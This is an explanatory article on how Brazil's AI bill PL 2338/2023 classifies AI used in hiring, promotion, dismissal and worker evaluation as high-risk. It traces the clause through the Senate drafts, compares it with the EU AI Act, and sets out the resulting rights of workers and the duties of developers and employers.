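# High-risk classification of employment and worker-management AI in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

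## The bill and its path through Congress

PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill) is a bill before Brazil's National Congress that would set general rules for artificial intelligence. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that employers use to recruit, promote, dismiss and evaluate workers. This item, referred to here as the employment clause, is item III of article 14 in the Senate's 2024 drafts. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, and the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has had it since March 2025. The employment clause will not be legally binding until both houses agree on one text and the president signs it.

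### How the bill sorts AI systems

The bill classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It would ban a few uses, including systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to harmful effect, social scoring by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. It would allow a longer list of high-risk uses, subject to extra duties. This list includes the employment clause, along with items on education, health care and the courts. All other uses would carry light duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

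The bill classifies AI systems by use, so the same software can fall under different risk levels. A language model that drafts a shop's product descriptions carries only light duties. If the shop uses the same model to rank job applicants, that use comes under the employment clause. Companies make the first classification themselves, in what the bill calls a preliminary assessment.

The duties depend on a company's role. A developer is a person or body that builds an AI system, or has it built, to sell it or use it in its own service. A deployer (*aplicador* in Portuguese) is a person or body that uses the system in its own name or for its own benefit. The deployer is usually the employer when AI is used in the workplace. For example, if a supermarket chain licenses CV-screening software, the chain is the deployer and the company that built the software is the developer. A chain that builds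 its own screening tool and uses it is both.

The bill would create a national system of regulators, the SIA (*Sistema Nacional de Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial*), to enforce its rules, rather than a single new AI agency. Existing regulators would continue to oversee their sectors. The ANPD, the country's data protection authority, would coordinate them and cover economic activities that have no regulator. The ANPD already enforces the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018.

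### Origins, 2022–2023

PL 2338/2023 began with a commission of jurists that Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed in early 2022. Its task was to draft a single text to replace three AI bills before the Senate, dating from 2019 to 2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the draft.

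Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), a committee agenda that reproduces a later Senate report on the bill, describes the commission's work. The commission sat from 30 March to 7 December 2022. It held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers over four days in April and May, and a two-day international seminar with 24 more speakers in June. It also received 103 written submissions. Its final report ran to more than 900 pages and ended with a draft bill. In May 2023, Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023, which was based largely on that draft.

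One of the three older bills, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had already passed the Chamber of Deputies when the jurists started work. The Senate was therefore writing a replacement for a text the Chamber had approved, and the Chamber now has to review that replacement.

On 15 August 2023, again on Pacheco's initiative, the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) to examine the jurists' proposal together with the other AI bills. The committee had thirteen full members, with Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes as vice-chair. On 17 August, Viana named Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who examines a bill and its amendments and writes the text that colleagues vote on. Gomes was also the bill's rapporteur on the Senate floor.

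The committee began by holding 14 hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, with 83 speakers on subjects from farming to cybercrime. Only one hearing, on 25 October, covered AI's effects on the labour market, along with research, education and national competitiveness, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of the bill's passage. On 28 November 2023 the vice-chair, Pontes, filed a substitute for the whole bill, which became amendment number 1. Gomes later accepted parts of it.

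In February 2024 the Senate's leadership combined ten AI bills into one procedure, and debate centered on PL 2338/2023. Two of the ten, one on advertising and one on criminal penalties, returned to separate procedures in June.

### The Senate drafts

Gomes rewrote the bill several times, each time as a full replacement draft, called a substitute text. Readers of a commentary from 2023 or 2024 need to know which version it covers.

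- May 2023: Pacheco's original bill.
- 24 April 2024: Gomes's preliminary substitute text.
- 7 June 2024: Gomes's first formal report, with a new version of it on 18 June.
- 4 July 2024: first revision of the report.
- 28 November 2024: second revision.
- 3 December 2024: third revision.
- 5 December 2024: fourth revision, which the committee approved the same day.

The Senado Federal log does not list the April text among the formal filings. Its entry for the committee's meeting that day covers only incoming papers, including a ruling by the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government and had been monitoring the national AI strategy. In his June report, as reproduced by Senado Federal, Gomes describes the court as wary of excessive or premature regulation and in favour of flexible rules that keep up with the technology.

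The committee cancelled a meeting planned for 12 June. When Gomes read the new version of his report on 18 June, senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for time to study it, and the committee agreed to hold more hearings. It held three on consecutive days at the start of July. The first covered risk classification, and its speakers included the technology director of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). A lawyer for the Unified Workers' Central (CUT), a trade union confederation, spoke at the second. Speakers at the third included the singer Marisa Monte and representatives of the banking federation and Google. Gomes read his revised text on 4 July, the day after the last hearing, so he had little time to incorporate what the speakers had said.

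On 9 July the committee put off its decision after Marcos Rogério, a senator who had already proposed several amendments, asked it to postpone both the debate and the vote. The committee then did little in public on the bill until late November, apart from one hearing on self-regulation on 4 September, where a CNI lawyer spoke.

In the last week before the committee vote, Gomes read a new text on 28 November and filed another on 3 December, when the committee was due to meet but postponed its meeting. On 5 December he filed the final text and the committee approved it. By then senators had proposed 198 amendments and withdrawn a few of them. According to the lists in the Senado Federal log, Gomes accepted 27 outright and 58 in part (number 183 appears in both lists) and rejected the rest. The only change to the lists between 3 and 5 December was that amendment 157, from Marcos Rogério, was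 added to those accepted outright. This is a poor guide to how much the wording changed, since a single amendment can rewrite an article. The worker provisions also changed between drafts.

### The floor vote of 10 December 2024

The committee's text went to the full Senate as amendment 199. Senators Randolfe Rodrigues and Rogério Carvalho had requested urgent treatment, which the Senate granted on 5 December, a few hours after the committee's decision. The Senate left the bill itself for the following week.

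Senators filed 45 more amendments during those days, numbered 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin, who had proposed a large share of them, withdrew 14. Gomes advised the Senate to reject the other 31. The leaderships of the Progressistas, the Workers' Party and the Liberal Party had each requested a separate vote on one amendment, which would have forced the Senate to take a position on it. None of these requests was still pending when the Senate voted.

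The Senate approved the committee's substitute, with a change of wording in article 44, without voting on the floor amendments one by one. The remaining amendments lapsed because they no longer had a text to amend.

The Senado Federal log records four senators as voting against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. There is no tally of votes in favour because the vote was symbolic, meaning that the chair declares the result without a roll call and dissenters ask to have their names noted. The list therefore does not show how many of the 81 senators had doubts. Malta and Gomes both belonged to the Liberal Party, so the split did not simply follow party lines.

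Senate rules require a supplementary round when a substitute replaces the original bill. Nobody filed an amendment in that round, and the Senate adopted the text the same day without a further vote. Seven other AI bills were archived, including PL 21/2020, the one the Chamber had passed.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. Under article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber reviews the bill. If it approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president for signature or veto. If it rejects the text, the bill goes to the archive. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the Chamber's changes but cannot add new ones.

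That last rule gives the Chamber a reason to bargain before it votes, since the Senate could otherwise strike out the Chamber's changes and restore its own wording. A special committee of the Chamber is examining the bill, with the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, talks with the Senate were still under way, and overdue business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, as happens in Brazil when urgent measures pass their deadlines. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also describes the report as unfinished and the vote as dependent on an understanding with the Senate.

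By mid-July the vote, initially delayed by a week, had slipped until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 3 August Patrícia Blanco, who chairs Congress's advisory council on the media, said that her council was still waiting for the special committee's report, according to Senado Notícias' account of a hearing on journalism and copyright, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Three weeks later, during the election campaign, Ribeiro was still the rapporteur and still promoting the subject, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported.

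On 5 November, after the presidential runoff of 25 October, Caldero (2026) still described the text as a bill in the Chamber in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. None of this coverage mentions a vote or a published report from Ribeiro. In early December 2026 the bill had most likely still passed only the Senate and was waiting in the Chamber.

The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's standing rules, bills from the Senate, like this one, are exempt from the general archiving of pending bills at that point, but special committees dissolve. If the bill is delayed past January, it would survive but need a new committee and possibly a new rapporteur.

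## Which workplace systems count as high-risk

In the version the Senate approved, the employment clause makes an AI system high-risk if its purpose is one of the following:

- recruiting, screening, filtering or evaluating candidates
- making decisions about promotions or about ending contractual work relationships
- evaluating the performance and behaviour of the people affected

The clause ends by naming three areas: employment, the management of workers, and access to self-employment.

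*IA e Trabalho* (Marcilio, 2025), a set of slides for a Senate human rights committee hearing, quotes the clause in full ten months after the vote. The quoted text matches the summary in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) of the version the Senate AI committee approved on 5 December 2024. The floor vote did not change the clause, so this wording went to the Chamber.

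### What each part covers

Recruitment is the broadest part of the clause. It covers CV filters, applicant rankings, scored tests and software that grades video interviews. Software that sorts candidates is included even if it rejects no one. The word *recrutamento* could also cover earlier steps, such as choosing who sees a job advertisement, though the clause does not mention advertising.

The part on promotion and termination refers to "decision-making" (*tomada de decisões*). It would likely cover a program that draws up a redundancy list for a manager to sign, because the bill classifies systems by purpose and the purpose of the list is to decide who leaves. The employer could argue that the program only advises, but such a program usually scores staff as well, which would bring it under the evaluation part anyway.

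Evaluation covers software that scores call-centre conversations, rates drivers or flags employees as unproductive. The clause does not name pay, hours, transfers or discipline short of dismissal. A system that decides these things is high-risk only if it also does something the clause lists. A payroll program that applies a fixed pay scale would therefore not be high-risk, but a bonus calculator would be if it scores each salesperson's performance.

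Access to self-employment is an area, not a separate use, so a system in that area still has to recruit, decide or evaluate. The obvious case is a delivery or ride-hailing platform that vets new couriers or drivers. The clause does not mention platforms, but it probably covers their workers even where they are not employees. It refers to contractual *work* relationships, and Brazilian law treats employment as only one kind of work relationship. (Zanatta and Rielli's English summary has "employment contracts", which is narrower than the Portuguese.)

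A platform could argue that it sells a matching service to independent businesses and has no work relationship with them. It could also argue that "access" covers vetting newcomers but not rating people who already work through the app. The second argument looks weak because the clause also mentions the management of workers, without limiting the term to employees. A regulator or court would have to settle both points.

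Some workplace tools also fall under other provisions. Biometric systems that recognise emotions are high-risk under their own item, so software that infers a candidate's emotions from facial expressions would be high-risk on two grounds. A tool that scores job applicants on their risk of committing a crime might be illegal. The approved article 13, reproduced in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, bans systems that assess personality or past behaviour to estimate that risk, and the ban is not limited to the police.

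### The words the Senate cut

The original May 2023 text, which Senado Federal published with the clause as item III of article 17, also listed the allocation of tasks (*repartição de tarefas*) and the monitoring (*controle*) of performance and behaviour. The June 2024 draft, in the agenda that Senado Federal issued, moved the clause to article 14 with its wording unchanged. The approved text includes neither *repartição de tarefas* nor *controle*.

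The first cut excludes software that assigns work, such as shifts, delivery orders or warehouse picks, and the second excludes software that monitors workers without evaluating them. Either kind can still be high-risk if it also evaluates people.

Gomes most likely made both cuts in his revision of 28 November 2024. *100 IA*, a study by the technology policy institute ITS Rio, found that the July revision changed nothing that affected its analysis of the high-risk list. This is weak evidence, because the study sorted tools into broad categories and a cut of a few words might not have changed its results. Zanatta and Rielli compared the November and December texts and list the shorter clause as unchanged. They report that the November revision removed other worker protections at the request of the industry confederation CNI, but they do not mention these two cuts.

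### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The original clause follows the Portuguese version of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act almost word for word. The EU amended its text before adopting it in 2024, and the employment item in its high-risk list (Annex III, point 4) is now broader than the Brazilian clause.

| Use of the system | Brazil, May 2023 and June 2024 | Brazil, approved text | EU AI Act, Annex III, point 4 |
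|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and evaluating candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes, including targeted job advertisements |
| Promotion and termination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other decisions affecting the terms of work | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Allocating tasks | Yes | No | Yes, if based on individual behaviour or personal traits |
| Monitoring performance and behaviour | Yes | No | Yes, together with evaluation |
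| Evaluating performance and behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The June draft classified any AI system that assigned work as high-risk, while the EU covers only systems that assign it based on a person's behaviour or characteristics. A program that sends the nearest free driver to each order would have been high-risk under the June draft, but it is probably not high-risk under the EU rules or the approved Brazilian text.

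Article 6 of the EU's AI Act also contains a general exemption. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so most tools that rank or score workers don't qualify.

ITS Rio applied the June draft to 110 AI tools in use in Brazil and found 38 (35%) potentially high-risk, compared with 18% in a similar European study. Only three of the 110 fell under recruitment and worker management, but ITS Rio warns that its sample does not reflect the market, so this count is weak evidence of how common such tools are. Health, farming and education made up 83% of the sample, while human resources was one of the three largest fields in the European study.

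### Likelihood, severity and influence on the decision

The approved article 14 opens by referring to the likelihood and severity of harm to the people affected, whereas the June draft listed the uses without that wording. Senator Vanderlan Cardoso had proposed very similar wording in *Emenda aditiva ao art.14, do substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*. He argued that risk depends on the application, not the sector. A hospital blade, for example, is dangerous as a scalpel but nearly harmless as scissors for cutting labels, so it makes no sense to impose the same duties on both. He said that treating every use of AI in a field as high-risk would add costs to low-risk products and discourage people from building them.

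The effect of the opening words is unclear. They may only explain why the listed uses are there, which would make every CV filter high-risk. Or they may add a test that each system has to meet, in which case a shop that hires two people a year could argue that its filter does little harm. This second reading would give employers much more room to classify their own systems as low-risk. Cardoso's version only requires likelihood and severity to be taken into account. Zanatta and Rielli's paraphrase of the December text is stricter, since it limits high-risk uses to those where both "are significant".

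Two other items on the list include an explicit test of the AI's influence. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is decisive for the outcome or for access to an essential service. AI in education must be a determining factor in selecting students, or be used to make decisive assessments of their progress or to monitor them. Since the senators included no such test in the employment clause, a tool that merely informs a recruiter's choice should count as high-risk.

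Cardoso's amendment would have exempted any listed system that did not *exclusively* determine the result, so an employer could have escaped the rules by having a person approve each decision. The only reason given for the exemption was one sentence about excluding technologies that are not fully identifiable as AI, which is a different matter. Similar wording ended up in the infrastructure item, with "decisive" in place of "exclusively".

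Article 16 of the June draft had a narrower exemption. Intermediate technologies that did not influence or determine a result or decision were not high-risk, even when used for a listed purpose. Software that converts CVs between file formats would qualify, but software that ranks them would not, because the ranking influences whose CV the recruiter reads first. A similar exemption probably remained in the approved text, although Zanatta and Rielli do not mention it in their account of the high-risk list.

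### The preliminary assessment

The rules for the preliminary assessment, in which companies classify their own systems, changed twice.

The May 2023 original required developers to assess every system before it reached the market or entered service. The June 2024 draft extended the duty to deployers, so an employer that licensed screening software would have had to assess it too. Developers and deployers had to keep the records for five years, whatever the result. Developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models, had to consider the uses they could reasonably expect, which would presumably include sorting job applications. Sector regulators could simplify or waive the assessment. A company that thought its system was not high-risk could send the regulator a reasoned petition along with the assessment.

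In the approved text, developers and deployers *may* carry out an assessment (*poderá realizar*). Article 12 treats this as good practice that can count in a company's favour under the penalty rules in article 50 and give it priority in conformity assessment procedures.

A CV ranker is still on the high-risk list whether or not anyone has assessed it, and an employer that skips the assessment still has the duties that come with a high-risk system. But there is no longer a guarantee that someone has considered whether the system is high-risk and recorded the answer. A rejected applicant or a regulator who wants to know why a company treated its software as low-risk may find no document to examine.

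Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, wants the Chamber to make the assessment mandatory again. It argues that companies need one to know which rules apply to them, and that requiring it would not hold back innovation because the bill already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Regulators could still excuse small companies and start-ups from the assessment, but not from the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The coalition fears that if small firms were exempt from those duties, large groups would let them develop risky products and then buy them. Oddly, its proposed wording keeps the rewards for good practice even though the assessment would be compulsory.

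The case for an optional assessment is mostly that it would reduce paperwork. Of the 110 tools in ITS Rio's sample, 72 were not high-risk, but under the June draft each of them would still have needed an assessment and five years of records unless a regulator waived the requirement. For a company whose only AI product monitors soil, this would have little benefit to anyone. The argument is weaker for recruitment software, which is nearly always high-risk and would take little work to assess. A researcher quoted by Brasil de Fato complained more generally that much of the bill had moved from rules to "good practices".

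### How regulators could change the list

Article 15 lets the regulators in the SIA add uses to the list in article 14 and specify how the listed ones apply. This power was in the bill from the start. In 2024 Senator Carlos Viana proposed deleting it, and Gomes refused, arguing that new applications appear too quickly for Congress to keep up by passing laws. Zanatta and Rielli report later pressure to weaken article 15, possibly with the federal government's support, but the power remained in the December text.

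Under the June draft, regulators adding a high-risk use had to consider how likely and how severe the harm was, and the use had to meet at least one of a long list of criteria. These included large-scale use, discriminatory bias, a history of harm, effects on a vulnerable group, and opacity that makes a system hard to supervise. The SIA could plausibly use these criteria to return task allocation to the high-risk list, since an app that assigns work to hundreds of thousands of couriers operates on a large scale and the couriers generally cannot see how it assigns the work.

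The process would be slow because regulators must first allow public participation and analyse the new rule's impact. According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, article 16 also lets the affected industries comment and provides for transition periods.

It is also unclear who would start the process for workplace systems, which are used in every sector. ITS Rio's table of sector bodies matches recruitment and worker management with the CFA, the federal council that regulates professional administrators. The labour ministry seems a more natural choice. The ANPD, as the default regulator, could also claim jurisdiction.

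The power can also favour employers. The June draft let sector regulators publish lists of uses that were not high-risk, so a regulator could have exempted certain kinds of hiring software.

Under the June draft, the lead authority could also reclassify an individual company's system after notifying the company and hearing its defence. It could order an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented study of the system's effects on fundamental rights. The original May 2023 bill gave regulators a similar power and mentioned penalties for fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessments. This power is harder to use when the company has not assessed its system and has no records to hand over.

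### Five workplace tools under the two texts

The following example is an illustration. Neither text has ever been in force, so there are no rulings to go by.

| Tool | June 2024 draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk | High-risk |
| Shift scheduler | Probably high-risk | Probably not, unless it scores workers |
| Keystroke monitor | Probably high-risk | Uncertain, depends on what it does with the data |
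| Interview-booking chatbot | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Delivery platform's account-deactivation tool | Probably high-risk | Probably high-risk |

A **CV ranker** screens applicants, a use both texts name, even if a recruiter reads the ranking and makes the final choice. The only doubt is whether a very small employer could rely on the opening words about likelihood and severity.

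The June draft probably covered shift schedulers, because deciding who works when is close to allocating tasks. Under the approved text, a scheduler that only matches staff availability to opening hours does nothing the clause lists. But if it gives the best shifts to the workers with the highest productivity scores, it becomes high-risk because the scoring evaluates performance.

The June draft named monitoring but joined it to evaluation with "and", so an employer could have argued that a system had to do both to count as high-risk. Under the approved text, a keystroke monitor that rates employees or flags idle ones is high-risk. A program that only records keystrokes for a manager to read is harder to classify. The employer would say that the manager does the evaluating, but a worker could answer that evaluation is the whole purpose of the recording. Such a program might not even meet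 the bill's definition of AI, which in the June draft required a system to infer something from the data it receives.

An interview-booking chatbot is part of recruitment in the ordinary sense, but offering candidates a choice of times does not affect who gets the job. The June exemption for intermediate technologies covers it, so it is not high-risk. The same should be true under the approved text if that exemption survived. If it did not, the company could still argue that harm is unlikely. A chatbot that also asks about experience or salary and turns some applicants away is high-risk, because it is screening them.

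An account-deactivation tool ends a courier's work through a platform, usually because of ratings, cancellations or suspected fraud. Both texts cover termination and the evaluation of behaviour, so the Senate's cuts make little difference here. Whether the bill covers the tool is still uncertain, because the platform's contract with the courier may not be a work relationship. A tool that only suspends accounts for a few days might fall outside the part on termination, but it would still evaluate behaviour.

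## What the classification requires of developers and employers

High-risk status gives applicants and workers extra rights and adds duties for the companies that build and use the system. Gomes's report of 28 November 2024, *Complementação de Voto*, set out these rules in close to their final form, and the article numbers used here follow that draft. The approved text seems to keep the same numbering. A technical note from early 2026 by CGI.br, the committee that coordinates internet governance in Brazil, cites articles 7, 12, 67 and 73 of the approved text, and all four match the draft. The December changes that Zanatta and Rielli describe mostly concern online speech and generative AI, so the duties on employers probably reached the Senate floor with at most minor wording changes.

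### The rights of applicants and workers

Article 5 applies to AI systems at every risk level. It gives people the right to know that they are dealing with AI, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. As CGI.br points out, other Brazilian laws already protect people's data and ban discrimination, so the article adds little for most systems.

Article 6 gives people affected by a high-risk system three more rights:

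- an explanation of the system's decision, recommendation or prediction
- the right to contest that output and ask for a review
- human review of decisions, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology

The first two rights cover recommendations and predictions, so an employer cannot deny these rights by arguing that a manager made the final choice. The right to human review refers only to decisions. An employer could argue that a score is a recommendation and that a human has already decided, but this argument is weak if the recruiter never opened the applicant's CV.

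Trade secrets limit the right to an explanation, and the state of the technology limits all three rights. Even so, the company must always take "effective and proportionate" measures. Article 7 requires the explanation to be free and in plain language. The regulator would set the deadlines and could simplify the procedure for small firms and start-ups.

These rights weakened as the bill went through the Senate. The May 2023 column below follows AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an unofficial English version of the original bill, and the June 2024 column follows the draft in Senado Federal's agenda.

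| | May 2023 | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that people can ask to have explained | All | High-risk, or with "relevant legal effects" | High-risk only |
| Content of the explanation | Listed in the bill | Listed in the bill | Left to regulation |
| Deadline | 15 days, extendable once | "Reasonable" | "Reasonable" |
| Exemption from human involvement | If impossible | If impossible or disproportionate | If impossible or disproportionate |
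| What the company must do instead | Reconsider the decision and repair any damage | Reconsider the decision | Take "effective alternative measures" |

The June list of contents would have given a rejected applicant the data the system processed and their source, the criteria and (where appropriate) their weighting in that person's case, and how much the system contributed to the decision. The November draft requires only that the information be sufficient, adequate and intelligible. A regulator could restore the list, but could also require much less.

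Article 8 contains the exemption from human involvement. The June version of the bill required the alternative measures to ensure that a person or a system reconsidered the contested decision in light of the affected person's arguments. Without that requirement, an employer could claim that running the CV through the same software again is enough.

It is also unclear whether the exemption covers human review. Article 8 refers to human *supervision*. The June version of article 6 granted "supervision or review", but the November version grants only review. A worker could argue that supervision means watching over a system in general, so the exemption does not affect the right to have a person review an individual decision. An employer would answer that article 8 covers the whole section on high-risk rights, and that the exemption would otherwise have little effect there.

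The June draft also required supervisors to know about the tendency to trust a system's output too readily and to be able to override or stop the system. In November this became a general requirement that they be able to understand, interpret, decide and intervene. Yet in the same report, Gomes gave the risk that operators may rely on results without questioning them as his reason for rejecting an amendment that would have taken AI used in the courts off the high-risk list if a human supervised it.

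### The end of the "relevant legal effects" test

Under the June draft, people could also claim the article 6 rights against a system that was not high-risk if it produced "relevant legal effects". The draft defined these as negative legal consequences that change, block or end something affecting a person's fundamental rights and freedoms. Gomes removed this test in November to tie the heavier duties to risk alone and give companies more legal certainty.

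The approved text limits these rights to high-risk systems. Zanatta and Rielli describe them that way, and Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's chart of the Senate-approved version, lists them under "High-Risk AI Rights".

This makes the wording of the employment clause more important. Suppose a scheduling program cuts a shop worker's hours without scoring anyone. Under the June draft, the worker could have sought an explanation because the program allocated tasks, which made it high-risk, or because a cut in hours might have counted as a relevant legal effect. The November draft removed both grounds. The worker would still have the general rights in article 5 and any rights the LGPD provides.

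### What the LGPD already gives workers

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data. This includes decisions that define a person's professional profile, so the article already covers some hiring and management software. The company must also provide clear information about its criteria and procedures, except for trade secrets. If it withholds information as a trade secret, the ANPD can audit the processing for discrimination.

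| | LGPD, article 20 | AI bill, article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Bill |
| Systems covered | Any that process personal data | High-risk AI only |
| Human makes the final choice | Probably no right | Explanation and contestation still apply |
| Reviewer must be human | No | Yes, unless article 8 excuses the employer |
| Trade secrets | Limit the information | Limit the explanation |

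The word "solely" is the main weakness of the existing right. Employers can avoid their obligation by having someone approve the software's output, even if that person approves nearly everything. The bill would remove this loophole for recruitment and evaluation tools. Agent Liability, a compliance website, describes the bill as extending explanations to a broader category of decisions.

The LGPD is broader in one respect because it applies regardless of risk level. The worker with the scheduling program could use article 20 if no manager had a real say in the hours. Article 72 of the bill preserves rights under other laws, so a person could rely on both the bill and the LGPD.

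### Governance duties

Article 18 lists separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Both need only make "reasonable efforts", in line with the state of the technology.

| | Developer (software vendor) | Deployer (employer) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Record the governance measures taken during development and give the deployer the information it needs | Document the relevant stages of the system's life cycle |
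| Testing | Test for safety, and log the system's operation to check accuracy and robustness | Document reliability and safety tests, and check results for accuracy and discrimination |
| Bias | Prevent and reduce discriminatory bias arising from the system's application | The same |
| Human supervision | No separate item | Document how far human supervision contributed to the results |
| Interpretation | Provide information for interpreting the results | The same |

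Developers must also be open about their policies on social responsibility and sustainability.

The employer has the explicit duty to look for discriminatory results because, although a vendor can test its software on sample CVs, only the employer sees who applied and who got the job. However, a small employer may hire too few people to notice a pattern, and would need the vendor to combine results from many clients. Article 18 requires companies in the supply chain to cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, subject to trade secret protection.

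The June draft required developers' training and test data to be representative, complete and free of errors, with statistical properties suited to the people affected. The November list drops that duty, along with the reference to data management as a way to prevent bias. Developers must still prevent bias, but without a specific rule on data. "Free of errors" was probably an impossible standard for any large collection of CVs, but representative data matter a great deal in recruitment because software that learns from past hiring can reproduce past preferences.

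Gomes also dropped the duty to appoint a governance officer, saying that companies should keep discretion over their internal structures. The June draft required developers to make results *explicáveis* (explainable), but the November draft refers to the *aplicabilidade* (applicability) of results, which makes little sense there and may be a drafting error.

An employer also becomes a developer if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose, for example by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Sector regulators can relax or waive the governance duties, and article 67 requires them to set different criteria for systems offered by small firms and start-ups.

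Public employers have extra duties under article 22. They must log who used a high-risk system, for which case and why, and publish their preliminary assessments. If the impact assessment shows risks that they cannot remove or substantially reduce, they must stop using the system.

Two articles require companies to report problems that appear later. Under article 42, they must report serious security incidents, including serious violations of fundamental rights, but only once the authorities have set the deadline and criteria. Under the broader duty in article 25, a company that learns of an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights must immediately tell the authorities and the other companies in the chain, and notify those affected "when necessary". A vendor that discovers its ranking tool marks down women would have to report it under article 25 even if no one considered it a security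 incident.

### The algorithmic impact assessment

Article 25 places the duty to carry out the assessment on the developer *or* deployer that puts a system on the market, if the system or its use is high-risk. The June draft placed it on the developer *and* the deployer, and did not mention the market. An employer that licenses software for its own use could argue that it puts nothing on the market and that the assessment is the vendor's job. One counterargument is that a deployer is by definition someone who uses a system, so including deployers would achieve little if use did not count. Another is that the employer introduces the software to its own recruiters. Article 18 opens with the same market wording, so the doubt extends to the employer's governance duties. The Chamber could settle the question by adding "or uses" to both articles.

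The company must finish the assessment before introducing the system and keep it up to date throughout the system's life, at a minimum by updating it after significant changes. A vendor that replaces the language model behind its CV ranker would probably have to update its assessment.

The algorithmic impact assessment must at least analyze the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce those risks, and how well the measures work. Companies can request the information they need from others in the AI supply chain, and can combine the assessment with the data protection impact report that the LGPD sometimes requires.

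The June draft was again more detailed, setting out four stages (preparation, identifying risks, reducing them, and monitoring) and requiring an estimate of how many people the system might harm. A qualified professional or team had to do the work, and the regulator could require outsiders in some cases. In the November draft, regulators decide when the public must take part. Gomes removed workers' right to participate, along with other protections.

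Developers must share their assessments with the ANPD and the sector regulators, under rules that regulation would define. The sharing duty does not mention deployers. The assessments' conclusions are public, except for trade secrets, and the public documents go into a database of high-risk AI under article 44. A job applicant could therefore look up the conclusions about a particular product, but would not normally see the full analysis or the test data.

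### Enforcement and liability

The ANPD would write the general rules on impact assessments and incident reports, receive anonymous complaints, and audit high-risk systems. It would most likely supervise a clothing retailer, which has no sector regulator. It is less clear who would supervise a bank's recruitment software, because the Central Bank supervises banking but has no particular expertise in hiring.

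The authorities can also order a company to carry out a preliminary assessment or submit an existing one. This partly makes up for the assessment being voluntary, but only for companies that have already attracted a regulator's attention.

The Ministry of Labour would have a minor role. Under article 58, it would help the SIA develop guidelines on reducing harm to workers, improving health and safety, valuing collective bargaining, and training. The article gives it no power to inspect AI systems or fine employers. An executive act would determine the SIA's membership, so the federal government could perhaps add the ministry, but article 58 mentions the ministry separately from the SIA's authorities. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to share data with labour inspectors to make their work more effective. Gomes recorded it as partly accepted, but in response to it and several related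 amendments he added only the guideline on training.

Article 50 lets regulators impose the following penalties:

- a warning
- a fine of up to R$50 million per infringement or, for private companies, up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes
- publication of the infringement
- a ban of up to five years from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules
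- temporary or permanent suspension of the system
- a ban on processing certain databases

The draft does not make clear which of the two limits on fines prevails. For a retail group with revenue of R$10 billion, 2% is R$200 million, four times the fixed limit of R$50 million. For a software vendor, suspension could be worse than a fine, because it can stop the vendor from supplying the product to any client. Public employers cannot be fined but can face the other penalties.

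People can also go to court, individually or collectively. Under article 36, the Civil Code and special legislation govern compensation claims outside consumer relations, which should include most claims by workers and applicants. The court must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, so high-risk status could affect which liability rules apply. Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position (*hipossuficiente*) or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Many rejected applicants would qualify on both grounds, and the company would then have to show, for example, that its software did not discriminate.

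None of these duties has a fixed start date, because any waiting period would run from the law's publication. Some would also need further regulation to work in practice. The ANPD must hold a public consultation and analyse the regulatory impact before it sets the procedure for penalties, so fines would probably come well after the first requests for explanations.

### The separate governance bill, PL 6.237/2025

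The federal government proposed PL 6.237/2025 to fix a possible constitutional defect in PL 2338/2023. Only the president can introduce bills that give new tasks to federal executive bodies, and a senator introduced PL 2338/2023. A company facing a fine could argue that the ANPD never validly received its powers over AI.

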